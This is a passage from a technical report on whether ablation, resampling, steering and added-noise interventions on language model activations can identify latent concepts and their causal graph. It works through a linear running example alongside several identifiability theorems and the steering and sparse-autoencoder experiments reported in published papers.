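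The rival with b = −0.5 is especially misleading because its edited w no longer depends on z1, which makes the intervention look like a hard intervention. An analyst who mistakes the matched resampling for an independent draw would therefore report z2 − 0.5·z1 as the second variable, and this would fit the data perfectly.

The mistake would barely lower the MCC, the usual score. On natural inputs, z2 − 0.5·z1 has a correlation of 0.95 with z2, so if the analyst recovers z1 perfectly, the MCC is 0.97, the same as in the first experiment above.

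This error grows with the dependence that remains. If the covariance between z1 and the edited z2 is k, the covariance test gives z2 − k·z1, since z1 has variance 1. A slight dependence, such as the one on prompt length that remains under ordinary resampling, would therefore cause only a small error, while close matching would cause a much larger one.

### Conditional means

Mean ablation by position or template can also be soft, but these theorems don't cover it. They assume the edited variable still has noise of its own. A conditional mean has none, so the edited data have no ordinary density and the density ratio between datasets is undefined.

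The theorem about constants can apply instead, although it may identify a different variable. Suppose the researcher replaces z2 with its average given the exact value of z1, and that average is z1 itself. The difference z2 − z1 is then always zero, whereas on natural inputs it equals the noise e. An analyst who looks for a constant readout would therefore recover e, even though the researcher meant to ablate z2.

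### Soft interventions with other latent variables

With linear mixing, *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* extends the ancestor result to non-Gaussian latent variables. Its Theorem 1 assumes one soft intervention per variable and the same non-proportionality condition as before. Each recovered coordinate is then a weighted sum of one true variable and its ancestors. In the paper's linear Gaussian example, the condition holds if the intervention changes the weight of every direct cause.

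Stronger nonlinearity improves the result. Theorem 2 assumes that an intervention changes the score in as many independent ways as possible, one for the target and one for each of its direct causes. In a linear Gaussian model, at most two of these changes can be independent, however many direct causes the target has. The paper gives quadratic causal relations as one case that satisfies the condition and proves that certain two-layer neural networks also satisfy it.

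Under this assumption, the analyst recovers the whole graph, and each variable remains mixed only with the direct causes that "surround" it. A cause surrounds a variable if it also directly affects everything that the variable directly affects. In the chain z1 → z2 → z3, z1 doesn't surround z2 because it has no direct effect on z3, so the analyst recovers z2 up to scaling. But z3 has no effects, so z2 surrounds it, and the analyst recovers only a mixture of z3 and z2.

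The theorem therefore helps least with variables that do not affect the other latent variables. In the running example, z2 would remain mixed with z1 even if their relationship were strongly nonlinear. This is unfortunate for ablation studies, because a variable that affects nothing else in its own layer is the easiest to edit without a propagation problem.

Zhang, Squires and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*, allow polynomial mixing. They aim to identify the model up to an equivalence class, whose members share the same graph and intervention targets and have variables that differ only in order, scale and an added constant. They don't assume that the analyst knows the number of latent variables or the target of any intervention.

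Their main condition, linear interventional faithfulness, requires that adding a weighted sum of other variables can never hide an intervention's effect on its target or on certain variables the target directly affects. The running example violates this because an intervention on z1 changes z2 but not z2 − z1, which equals e. The same happens in any model with linear causal relations and additive noise, so the condition requires some nonlinearity.

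Suppose instead that z2 = z1² + e and that an intervention raises the variance of z1 from 1 to 2 without changing its mean. The mean of z2 + c·z1 then rises by 1 for every c, so the change is detectable in every such sum.

*Score-based Causal Representation Learning* reports that Zhang and colleagues obtain the ancestor order in general, and full recovery if the graph is a polytree, which has at most one path between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Concepts in a language model probably don't form a polytree, since one concept can easily affect another both directly and through a third.

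Buchholz and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about results that assume polynomial mixing. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so if a rival model exists under general mixing, some polynomials are close to the true mixing function and others are close to the rival's. A theorem that excludes the rival only for exact polynomials is therefore of little use for a network that is only approximately polynomial. Preferring simpler polynomials could help, but only if the true function is easier to approximate than its rivals, which is hard to verify.

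### Using the range of a variable

A soft intervention may leave a variable dependent on its causes but make the variable's range independent of them. Ahuja and colleagues' Theorem 3 shows that this can be enough to separate that variable from other variables if the mixing is a polynomial and the latent variables are bounded.

The running example can't illustrate this, because a Gaussian variable has no bounds. Suppose instead z1 is uniform between 0 and 1, and z2 is z1 plus noise that is also uniform between 0 and 1. On natural inputs, z2 lies between z1 and z1 + 1, so its range depends on z1. After independent resampling, z2 can lie anywhere between 0 and 2, whatever z1 is.

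After resampling, a readout z2 + b·z1 lies between b·z1 and 2 + b·z1, so its range does not depend on z1 only if b = 0. The analyst can use this to remove the mixing without testing whether z1 and z2 are uncorrelated.

The range test also works for some soft edits. Suppose the researcher draws the replacement from an input with a similar z1 on 90% of runs and from any input on the other 10%. The new z2 is still correlated with z1, so the covariance test would identify the wrong variable. The range test identifies the right one, because every value of z2 between 0 and 2 is now possible for every z1. Without the random 10%, the range test would fail too, because a low z1 would still exclude the highest values of z2.

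With more than two latent variables, the result separates them into groups. The recovered target depends on one group, and the coordinates whose ranges are independent of the target depend on another. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* lists full recovery when the variables are bounded and each has a suitable soft intervention.

The range test is likely to be fragile in practice. It depends on the most extreme values, which are rare in the data, and a single outlier can change an estimated range. For Gaussian variables it gives no information, because every readout can take any value regardless of b.

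### Conditions and guarantees

The table brings together the results for resampling and its soft variants.

| Edit | Main conditions | What the analyst can recover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| one independent resampling per variable, propagating | Gaussian variables with linear causal relations; smooth injective mixing; a changed mean or variance for variables without causes | variables up to permutation and scaling; graph |
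| one independent resampling per variable, propagating | linear mixing; smooth causal relations with additive noise; a changed distribution for variables without causes | variables up to permutation and scaling; graph |
| resampling from two different datasets per variable | smooth invertible mixing; positive density everywhere; known pairs | variables up to an invertible function of each; graph too, if the edits propagate and natural data are available |
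| resampling from the natural data within one layer | two correlated variables; linear mixing | variables up to permutation and scaling, but not the arrow |
| matched resampling, propagating | Gaussian variables with linear causal relations; smooth injective mixing; more than the noise changes | variables up to a linear mixing; ancestor order |
| matched resampling, propagating | linear mixing; non-proportional changes in the score | each variable mixed with its ancestors; ancestor order |
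| matched resampling, propagating | linear mixing; strongly nonlinear causal relations | each variable mixed with surrounding causes; graph |
| matched resampling, propagating | polynomial mixing; linear interventional faithfulness | ancestor order; full recovery for polytrees |
| partly matched resampling | polynomial mixing; bounded variables; a range that doesn't depend on the causes | blocks of variables |
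| mean given all of a variable's causes | additive noise; the conditions of the theorem about constants | the variable's noise, instead of the variable |

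## What can adding a vector or noise identify?

Adding a constant or random noise to a variable preserves its dependence on its causes, whereas resampling the variable detectably breaks that dependence. If the latent variables are Gaussian, additive edits are still enough to recover them up to an affine map. But if the causal relations are linear, these edits give no information about which variables cause which.

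### The density ratio under a shift

Suppose a researcher adds 2 to z2 on every run. As with resampling, the analyst compares how common each observation is with and without the intervention, and the unknown mixing function cancels from the ratio. In the running example, the log of the ratio is

2(z2 − z1) − 2

On the usual input, with z1 = 4 and z2 = 5, this log ratio is 0, so the observation is as common after the shift as before. Resampling gave a quadratic log ratio, but here the quadratic terms cancel because a shift moves a Gaussian distribution without changing its shape.

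Adding 2 to z1, with z2 responding, gives a log ratio of 2·z1 − 8. The two log ratios are different linear functions of z1 and z2, so together they determine both variables up to an affine map. If the analyst estimates the log ratios with classifiers, as for resampling, the shifts must be small enough for the datasets to overlap, because a classifier that separates two datasets perfectly estimates the ratio poorly.

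Buchholz and colleagues prove the general result in their Theorem 3, which keeps the conditions of their Theorem 1 but allows any combination of hard, soft and shift interventions. Under these conditions, the latent variables of any two models that fit the data differ only by an invertible linear map, once the means are set to zero.

The proof has to exclude rival models in which the shift is some other change, such as a change in variance. A change in variance gives a log ratio whose slope is zero in every direction at some point. A shift gives a linear log ratio, which has no such point, and a smooth invertible change of variables can't create one. So the intervention must also be a shift in the rival model, which means that a linear function of that model's variables equals a linear function of the true ones.

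For shifts, one fewer intervention than variables appears to be enough (this argument is the report's own). In the running example, a shift of z1 alone determines z1. Given z1, the remaining noise e is a standard normal variable, and the rival's remaining noise must be one too. The only smooth invertible maps that take a standard normal to itself send e to e or to −e, so the rival is still a linear function of the original.

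The log ratio is linear only because the noise is Gaussian. If e had a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off as exp(−|e|), adding 2 to z2 would give a log ratio of |e| − |e − 2|. This equals −2 whenever e is below 0 and 2 whenever e is above 2, so the dataset could not be used to distinguish e = −1 from e = −3.

### Why every causal graph fits

Since z2 − z1 = e, the log ratio for the shift of z2 is 2·e − 2, which depends only on z2's own noise. The log ratio for the shift of z1 depends only on z1, which has no causes and so is just its own noise. Shifts therefore identify the noise terms, but many causal models share the same ones.

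One of them is the rival model from the first section, in which z1 and e are independent latent variables and h = (2·z1 + e, z1 + e, z1). Adding 2 to z2 in the original model changes h by (2, 2, 0), and adding 2 to e in the rival model does the same. Adding 2 to z1 changes h by (4, 2, 2) in both models. The rival model therefore fits the natural data and both shifts, although it has no arrow between its latent variables. A third model, in which e causes z2, fits equally well.

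| Latent variables | Arrow | What the researcher shifted, if h moves by (2, 2, 0) | What the researcher shifted, if h moves by (4, 2, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| z1 and z2 | z1 → z2 | z2 | z1 |
| z1 and e | none | e | z1 |
| e and z2 | e → z2 | e | z2 |

For any number b, the variables z1 and e + b·z1 also fit, with an arrow of strength b from the first to the second. Buchholz and colleagues generalize this in Fact 2, proving that every causal graph without loops is compatible with the data if every intervention changes only the mean or variance of a variable's noise. They build the new graph from the old noise terms and change the mixing function to compensate.

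An analyst who reported z1 and e instead of z1 and z2 would still get an MCC of 0.85, because e has a correlation of 0.71 with z2. So an analyst can get a fairly high score and still miss the causal link altogether.

Some outside knowledge would resolve the ambiguity. If the analyst knew that the latent variables were independent, so that each consisted only of its own noise, shifts would identify them up to permutation, scaling and an added constant. An analyst with both steering and resampling data knows which edit produced each dataset, and could instead apply the theorem for hard interventions to the resampling data alone.

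### Added noise and causal tracing

Fact 2 covers added noise as well. If a researcher adds independent Gaussian noise of variance 2 to z2, the variance of e rises from 1 to 3, and the log ratio becomes

e²/3 − 0.55

This again depends only on e. The model without arrows explains the same data as an increase in the variance of its second variable.

Causal tracing, a method for locating where a language model stores facts, adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings (input vectors) of some of the words in a prompt. The noise affects many coordinates at once, so this isn't a single-node intervention. But the construction behind Fact 2 works regardless of how many noise terms change or whether they change independently. So if the latent variables have linear causal relations, adding this noise cannot reveal the arrows between them.

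That does not count against the other half of causal tracing, in which the researcher restores individual activations from the uncorrupted run and checks whether the original answer returns. Restoring an activation replaces its value instead of adding to it. The result also concerns how the network's output depends on that activation, not any latent variables behind the network.

### When a shift is informative

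Zhang and colleagues list shifts among the soft interventions their theorem covers, which seems to contradict Fact 2. The results differ because they assume linear interventional faithfulness, meaning that adding a weighted sum of other variables can't hide an intervention's effects. This assumption fails when causal relations are linear.

They illustrate the failure with a model that is identical to the running example except that z1 has mean 0. Each intervention adds 1 to the variable it targets. A model in which e causes z2, as in the last row of the table above, fits the data equally well, so the analyst could attribute the shift of the cause to the effect and reverse the arrow.

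A nonlinear relation can help, but it doesn't always (the next two examples are the report's own). Suppose z2 = z1² + e, and the researcher adds 2 to z1, which moves its mean from 3 to 5. Consider

z2 − 8·z1 = (z1 − 4)² − 16 + e

The old and new means are equally far from 4, so this quantity has the same distribution before and after. The assumption fails, although the earlier change in variance satisfied it in the same model.

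With z2 = z1³ + e, the same shift raises the mean of z2 by 104. The only weighted sum whose mean stays the same is z2 − 52·z1, but its variance rises from 653 to 1,133. The shift therefore changes the distribution of every weighted sum, so the assumption holds for this intervention. To rely on the assumption for steering data, a researcher would need some reason to believe that the relationship between the concepts is more like the cubic than the quadratic.

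### The same shifts, with and without propagation

In the shifts above, z2 changed in response to z1. Steering within a layer leaves z2 unchanged. Whether the analyst assumes that z2 responds to z1 can determine which variables they recover.

Suppose two steered datasets move the average activation by (4, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 0). If the analyst assumes that both edits stayed within the layer, each movement must come from changing one latent variable alone. The variables are then z1 and e, since h = z1·(2, 1, 1) + e·(1, 1, 0). If the analyst assumes that effects propagate, the graph with z1 and z2 also fits, as does every other graph built from the same noise. The data fit both assumptions equally well.

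A researcher who steers z1 within the layer, without changing z2, moves the average by (2, 0, 2) instead.

| Movements of the average activation | Variables if edits stay within the layer | Variables if edits propagate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 0) | z1 and e | z1 and z2, z1 and e, or many other pairs |
| (2, 0, 2) and (2, 2, 0) | z1 and z2 | no model fits |

No propagating model fits the second row. In such a model, the log ratios of separate single-node shifts each depend on a different noise term, so they must be uncorrelated on natural inputs. The log ratios here are 4·z1 − 2·z2 − 10 and 2(z2 − z1) − 2, and their correlation is −0.71. An analyst could check this correlation to test whether steering data are consistent with propagating single-node shifts. Passing the test doesn't show that the edits propagated, as the first row illustrates.

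Assuming no propagation therefore gives a stronger result than Theorem 3, because it recovers the individual variables up to permutation, scaling and an added constant. But the result depends on the vectors the researcher chose. With two random vectors within the plane of natural activations, the same procedure would have recovered the coordinates along those vectors. To conclude that the coordinates are concepts, the researcher must already know that each vector changes one concept.

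### Can behaviour single out a steering vector?

Researchers usually judge a language model's steering vector by its effect on the generated text. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this effect cannot determine a unique vector. They call a vector v identifiable if no other vector, apart from multiples of v, has the same effect on the outputs for all prompts and steering strengths.

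The argument uses a linear approximation. For small edits, adding αv changes the output scores by about αJv, where the Jacobian J contains the slope of each output score with respect to each coordinate of the activation. If some nonzero vector v0 satisfies Jv0 = 0, then v and v + v0 have the same effect on the outputs under this approximation. Any multiple of v0 also works, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v.

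The running example shows the problem when the next step computes only h1 + h3. On the usual input, h = (9, 5, 4) and the output is 13. Adding (1, 1, 0) raises z2 by 1 and gives an output of 14. Adding (0, −1, 1) raises z1 by 1 and lowers z2 by 1, but also gives 14. Both modified activations lie on the plane of natural activations.

This ambiguity arises because the output discards information. It disappears if the researcher records enough of a later layer for the mapping to be injective, whereas the ambiguity in Fact 2 remains even if the researcher observes everything.

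Whether a language model has directions v0 with Jv0 = 0 is an empirical question. The models have far more output scores than activation dimensions, so there might be no such direction. J also varies between prompts, and Jv0 = 0 must hold for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that more prompts don't help if they all share the same directions without effect, but they don't show that prompts share such directions.

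To estimate how many such directions there are, they collected activations from 200 prompts and counted the directions in which the activations varied noticeably. They found 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, depending on the layer. They treat the rest as having no effect on behaviour, and give its share as roughly 94% and 87%. (Their formula, applied to these counts, gives about 99% and 94%.)

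These counts don't measure J. Activations can fail to vary in a direction that would still affect the output. In the running example, natural activations never leave the plane, but a later layer that depends on h1 responds to an edit that moves them off it. The number of prompts also limits the count. With one activation per prompt, the activations from 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's dimensions would look unused regardless of what the model computes. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not shown that the two kinds of direction coincide.

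### What the steering experiments found

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested behaviour directly. For each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), they built a steering vector from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and applied it at the middle layer. They then added a random vector perpendicular to it and compared the outputs on 100 new prompts, using classifiers to score the trait.

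The difference was small. They measured it with Cohen's d, the difference in average scores divided by their standard deviation, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, Cohen's d averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. But the random vectors had length 1, which would be a minor change by comparison if the steering vector was much longer.

Other tests were less clear. With 50 random directions per trait, the average Cohen's d was above 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. In tests with different kinds of prompts, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The authors attribute this to greater variance in the classifiers' scores, but that explanation is weak because d is already divided by the standard deviation.

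They also compared the usual steering vector with the direction in which activations varied most. The two were often nearly perpendicular, and for sentiment in Llama they were partly opposed (cosine −0.54). Yet d was at most about 0.25 in every case. They interpreted this as evidence that many vectors are equivalent. A simpler explanation is that neither vector changed the trait scores much. The direction of greatest variation has no natural sign, so if adding it had a strong effect, it should sometimes have steered the model away from the trait.

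The raw output scores did change substantially. In Qwen, steering for formality moved them by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by a further 40.9. Across the five traits, the second shift was 85% to 105% as large as the first in Qwen and 54% to 84% as large in Llama.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison. Replacing the steering vector with a random one moved Qwen's formality outputs by 57.8, while adding a perpendicular vector moved them by 40.9. But replacing the vector also removes the original effect. If the removed and added effects are perpendicular, the expected distance is √(43.7² + 40.9²), or about 60, so the gap doesn't show that the perpendicular vector had an unusually small effect.

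The experiments support a narrower claim than the title makes. Classifier scores for one trait often fail to distinguish vectors that have quite different effects on the model's outputs. A trait score is a single number, so on a given prompt, small edits in any direction perpendicular to its gradient leave it unchanged. Even this narrower finding is a problem for anyone who uses such scores to argue that a vector represents a concept.

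The paper calls for structural constraints, such as independence, sparsity or invariance across environments, to make the vectors unique. It doesn't prove that any of these would work, or test them.

### Learning from differences between texts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) uses sparsity in this way and gives a proof. The autoencoder is trained on differences between the activations of two texts. These differences come from natural shifts in the inputs, not from edits to activations.

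Two descriptions of a picture frame might differ in colour and texture but agree in shape. If activations are a linear function of concepts, h = Ac, the difference between the two descriptions' activations depends only on the concepts that changed. The method can therefore handle a model with more concepts than dimensions, as long as the number of concepts that vary within pairs doesn't exceed the number of dimensions.

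The autoencoder has a linear encoder and decoder, each with an added constant. It has to reconstruct each difference while using few nonzero coordinates on average. The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- Activations depend linearly on concepts.
- The directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent.
- The changes in the data span all the varying concepts.
- For any two varying concepts, some pairs change the second while leaving the first fixed, and the sizes of the changes have a continuous distribution.

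The first three are enough to recover the changes up to an invertible linear map. With the fourth, and with the sparsity limit set to the true average number of changes, the autoencoder recovers them up to permutation and scaling, because any other linear mixture would need more nonzero coordinates. This resembles the result about ablating overlapping sets of variables, which also requires some data in which one variable stays fixed while another varies.

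In the running example, suppose some pairs of texts differ only in z1 and others only in z2. With z1 and z2 as coordinates, each pair differs in one coordinate. With z1 and e, a change in z1 alone would alter both coordinates, so the autoencoder chooses z1 and z2. But if a change in z1 also changes z2 and leaves e fixed, z1 and e are the sparser coordinates, and the autoencoder recovers e instead of z2. As with steering, the answer depends on whether effects propagate, but here that is determined by the texts rather than assumed by the analyst.

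The continuity assumption fits language poorly because a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a text is in English or French, can change only by a fixed amount. Joshi and colleagues mention that a weaker but more technical condition also suffices.

They tested the method on final-layer activations from two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. The table gives the MCC for Gemma. It compares the method with the best of four other sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct activations instead of differences, and with a linear probe trained on concept labels.

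| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best other sparse autoencoder | Linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| gender changes | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| two concepts, sometimes changing together | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| two correlated concepts, changing one at a time | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
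| refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Bias in Bios (biographies) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The method's advantage is clearest on the correlated concepts. When each pair changes only one concept, taking differences removes the correlation that causes errors in the other autoencoders. The first two datasets vary a single concept, so they hardly test whether the method can separate concepts. On the last four, which use more realistic text, the advantage is small, and for refusal and biographies it is within the variation between runs.

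The learned directions also worked for steering. A direction that changes English to French, learned from words about occupations, transferred to words for household objects, while directions from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. In text generation, a direction learned from the biographies needed less strength than its competitor to produce mostly female pronouns.

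Better steering doesn't always go with better recovery of the concepts, which complicates the case for identifiability. The theory assumes that the autoencoder has exactly as many coordinates as there are varying concepts, but the language model experiments used as many as the activation has dimensions. In a separate test, Joshi and colleagues found that extra coordinates improved steering but substantially lowered the MCC. They describe the evidence as preliminary and don't claim that their method is better in general.

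### What a successful steering experiment shows

Suppose adding a vector makes a model refuse requests it would otherwise answer. In their position paper on causality, Joshi and colleagues argue that this kind of experiment supports the claim that intervening at this point changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't support the claim that the vector is the refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreak attempts.

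The vector might combine refusal with other concepts, or act on something that affects refusal only indirectly. Measuring only the refusal rate can't distinguish these possibilities from a vector that changes refusal alone. Even a researcher who records every later activation may not be able to tell from shifts whether the vector acts on a concept or on that concept's noise, as with z2 and e.

If activations h are a linear function of concepts c, h = Ac, as the sparse shift autoencoder assumes, then adding a correctly recovered direction gives exactly the activation of a text in which one concept has changed and the others have not. A researcher can test this by finding or writing such a text and comparing its activation with the edited one, rather than checking only the model's behaviour.

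In the running example, a text that raises z2 by 1 and leaves z1 unchanged moves the activation from (9, 5, 4) to (10, 6, 4). Adding (1, 1, 0) gives the same activation, while adding (0, −1, 1) gives (9, 4, 5). Both edits raise the output h1 + h3 to 14, but only the first matches the activation the text produces.

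## Why do activations the network never produces break the theorems?

In the running example, adding (1, 1, 0) to an activation gives an activation that some text could produce. But zeroing h1 turns (9, 5, 4) into (0, 5, 4), which no text could produce, because z1 = 4 and z2 = 5 cannot sum to 0. Researchers tend to call an activation "off-distribution" whether natural inputs produce it rarely or never, but only activations that the network never produces violate the theorems' assumptions.

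### Two meanings of "off-distribution"

In the first situation, the latent variables take an unusual combination of values, but the mixing function still applies. In Ahuja and colleagues' images of two balls, the first ball's position limits where the second can be. An intervention can put the second ball anywhere, so the picture may be unlike any in the natural dataset. However, the same renderer draws it, and the balls' coordinates still describe it completely.

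In the second situation, no setting of the latent variables produces the observation. Suppose someone erases half a ball from one of the pictures in an image editor. No coordinates produce the new picture, so it lies outside the range of the mixing function.

A hard intervention on a variable with causes normally creates unusual combinations of values, and the theorems use them. In the bounded variant of the running example, z1 is uniform between 0 and 1, and z2 is z1 plus uniform noise. Resampling z2 independently produces combinations of z1 and z2 that never occur naturally in a third of the runs. The range test for recovering z2 works only because of those combinations.

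Activations outside the image arise when an edit changes some activations and leaves others that normally go with them. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that taking some coordinates from one natural activation and the rest from another always gives a natural activation if and only if the set of natural activations is a Cartesian product. In a Cartesian product, every value of one coordinate occurs with every combination of the others. A disc of radius r centred at the origin is not a product, because combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc.

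The same theorem covers both meanings of "off-distribution", depending on whether one applies it to the latent variables or the activations. In the bounded variant, the values of the latent variables don't form a product set, so resampling one variable creates new combinations. The activations in the running example don't form a product set either, because h2 and h3 determine h1, so resampling h1 alone takes the activation outside the image.

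In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) make a similar distinction between the hidden units they plant in language models. Half of the units respond when an edit overshoots along a direction in which activations naturally vary, and the other half respond only to edits along directions with very little natural variation.

### How far each edit goes

In the running example, an activation lies |h1 − h2 − h3|/√3 from the plane of natural activations. The middle column of the table gives the root-mean-square of this distance when a researcher edits h1 alone (this report's calculations).

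The last column covers edits to z2 along its own direction, (1, 1, 0), which stay on the plane. The useful measure for these edits is how far z2 is from the value z1 predicts. Before the edit, z2 given z1 has mean z1 and standard deviation 1, so the column gives the root-mean-square gap in conditional standard deviations.

| Edit | Applied to h1: distance from the plane | Applied to z2: gap from the value z1 predicts |
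| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 1 |
| zero ablation | 3.70 | 3.16 |
| mean ablation | 1.29 | 1 |
| resample ablation | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| adding 2 | 1.15 | 2.24 |

Adding an amount a to h1 alone moves the activation a distance of a/√3 from the plane, while adding any multiple of (1, 1, 0) leaves it on the plane.

Resampling produces larger distances than mean ablation in both columns. By itself, a resampled h1 has its usual distribution, but its new value can be high when h2 and h3 are low, or the reverse, while the mean is never far from the middle. The extra squared distance again comes from the variance of the inserted value.

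Redwood Research argued for resampling on the grounds that it keeps activations within their usual distribution. That is true of the resampled component, but its combination with the other components can be less natural than after mean ablation. Mean ablation, however, can set a component to a value it never takes, such as a mean of 5 when the component is always either 0 or 10.

Checking one component at a time will miss the problem. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting models that score other models' answers, fits a separate Gaussian to each component and flags patched activations more than two standard deviations from the mean. In the running example, this rule would flag every zero ablation of h1, because 0 is 2.7 standard deviations from the mean of 6. It would never flag mean ablation, and it would flag about 5% of resampled values, the same rate as for natural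 ones.

Measuring the distance from the plane has the opposite problem, because it misses edits that stay on the plane but produce unusual values. Grant and colleagues use this type of measure for real networks. They fit a flat surface to nearby natural activations and measure the distance from it. In the running example, the distance from the plane is zero for every edit in the last column of the table, including the zero ablation that puts z2 more than three standard deviations from its usual value.

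Replacing the whole vector (h1, h2, h3) with its value on another input also gives a distance of 0. But everything computed from that vector is then the same as if the network had run on the other input, so this replacement can't isolate the effect of one variable. Replacing the whole vector with its mean gives a distance of 0 here only because the natural activations form a plane. If they formed a circle, the mean would be at its centre, away from every natural activation.

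### Which assumptions fail

In all the theorems, interventions change the distribution of z but never the mixing function f. When a researcher zeroes h1, the activations change from (z1 + z2, z2, z1) to (0, z2, z1). This changes f and leaves the distribution of z1 and z2 the same. If f could differ between environments, the datasets would no longer constrain one another, because an analyst could explain any difference between them as a change in f.

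The theorems also require a map from observations back to latent variables. Ahuja and colleagues require one encoder and one decoder to reconstruct both the natural and the interventional data. Buchholz and colleagues write the density ratio in terms of f⁻¹(x), the inverse of the mixing function. In the running example, this inverse exists only on the plane, so an analyst can compute z1 and z2 from an activation in several ways that give the same values for every natural activation but different values after an edit.

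| How to read (z1, z2) | From (9, 5, 4) | After zeroing h1: (0, 5, 4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (h3, h2) | (4, 5) | (4, 5) |
| (h3, h1 − h3) | (4, 5) | (4, −4) |
| (h1 − h2, h2) | (4, 5) | (−5, 5) |
| from the nearest point on the plane | (4, 5) | (1, 2) |

The natural data give no reason to prefer any of these. The function f does not map any of the four answers in the last column back to (0, 5, 4), so none of them meets the requirement to reconstruct the edited data.

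The density ratio also fails, because every natural activation lies on the plane and resampling h1 almost always moves the activation off it. The two datasets therefore share essentially no activations, so there is no finite ratio to compare. A classifier can separate them perfectly by computing h1 − h2 − h3, without learning anything about z1 or z2.

Finally, the theorems assume that the number of latent variables is the same with and without intervention. Natural activations fill a plane, while activations with a resampled h1 fill three-dimensional space. No model in the class studied by Buchholz and colleagues fits both datasets. Two latent variables can produce only a surface, which can't fill the space that the resampled activations do, and three latent variables, each with its own noise, would spread the natural activations beyond the plane into a three-dimensional region.

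### Natural activations that lie close to a plane

The activations in a real network may lie only close to a plane, not exactly on it. Suppose h1 has some noise of its own, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then h1 is a third latent variable, resampling it is an ordinary stochastic hard intervention, and all the assumptions above formally hold.

Estimating the density ratio would still be difficult in practice because few ablated activations would be close to natural ones. Mean ablation would put h1 about 22 standard deviations from the value that h2 and h3 predict, resampling about 32, and zero ablation about 64. Only about 8% of resampled activations would be within three standard deviations of the natural relation.

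With noise, the two meanings of "off-distribution" therefore differ only in degree. The more precisely the other activations predict the edited one, the harder it is in practice to tell an unusual combination from an impossible one.

### When a later layer hides the problem

An edit can move activations off the plane at one layer and still produce ordinary-looking activations at the next. Suppose the analyst sees only y = (h1 + h3, h2), which is (2·z1 + z2, z2) on natural inputs. Natural inputs can give y any pair of values, so no edit can take y outside the image.

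Zeroing h1 on the usual input gives y = (4, 5). A natural input with z1 = −0.5 and z2 = 5 would give the same y. In general, the ablation looks like an intervention that keeps the value of z2 and replaces z1 with (z1 − z2)/2.

This is a two-node intervention. The apparent z1 has mean 0 instead of 3, and the rule for z2 has changed from z1 + e to 3 − 2·z1 + noise. The edited data still have a valid description in terms of z1 and z2, but it doesn't match the researcher's intention or meet the conditions of the single-node theorems.

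### Adding a third latent variable

Another option is to accept that the edited network has three latent variables. A convenient choice for the third is

w = h1 − h2 − h3

so that h = (z1 + z2 + w, z2, z1). On natural inputs, w is always 0. With w included, every edit to h corresponds to some setting of the latent variables, and the analyst can ask which theorems apply to data from a later layer. (This application of the theorems is the report's own.)

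The affine result of Ahuja and colleagues requires the support of the latent variables to contain a small ball, which must now be three-dimensional. This condition applies to the natural and interventional data together, so the natural data don't have to fill the ball alone.

Setting h1 to a constant doesn't help, because each constant adds only one more plane of activations, and no finite number of planes together contains a ball. Natural activations lie on the plane h1 = h2 + h3, zero ablation adds the plane h1 = 0, and mean ablation adds the plane h1 = 6.

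The proof then fails at the step where it compares polynomials. The polynomial

h1·(h1 − h2 − h3)

is 0 on every natural run and on every run with h1 set to 0, but not in general. The later layers could include any multiple of it without affecting the data.

When ablations set h1 to k different constants, any nonzero polynomial that vanishes on all the data must have degree at least k + 1. So if the later layers are polynomials of degree k or less, the data determine them completely as functions of h. A different proof might use this to recover the variables from constant ablations, but the existing proof does not cover this case.

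Resampling h1 does make the values of (h1, h2, h3) fill three-dimensional space, because the new value of h1 is independent of h2 and h3. So if the later layers are a suitable polynomial, the analyst can recover all three variables up to an affine map. The extra variable makes the condition on the later layers stricter, and for polynomials of degree 2 the analyst has to record at least ten numbers instead of six.

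In the natural data, w is constant while z1 and z2 vary freely, as the theorem about constants requires. The analyst can therefore swap the usual roles, treating the resampled data as the main dataset and the natural data as the one with a fixed variable. Under the theorem, the analyst can then recover w up to scaling and an added constant.

But no text changes w. It measures how far an edit has broken the usual relation between the activations, rather than representing a concept. Grant and colleagues discuss a similar case from Makelov and colleagues, who define dormant subspaces as directions along which activations do not vary across a model's inputs, so any variation along them must come from an edit.

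The researcher can isolate other variables by adding datasets in which those variables are constant. Mean ablation of h1 isolates h1, and the same holds for h2. In the running example, h2 is a copy of z2, but the theorem would still isolate h2 if it mixed several concepts. So the guarantee again covers only quantities that the researcher could already read.

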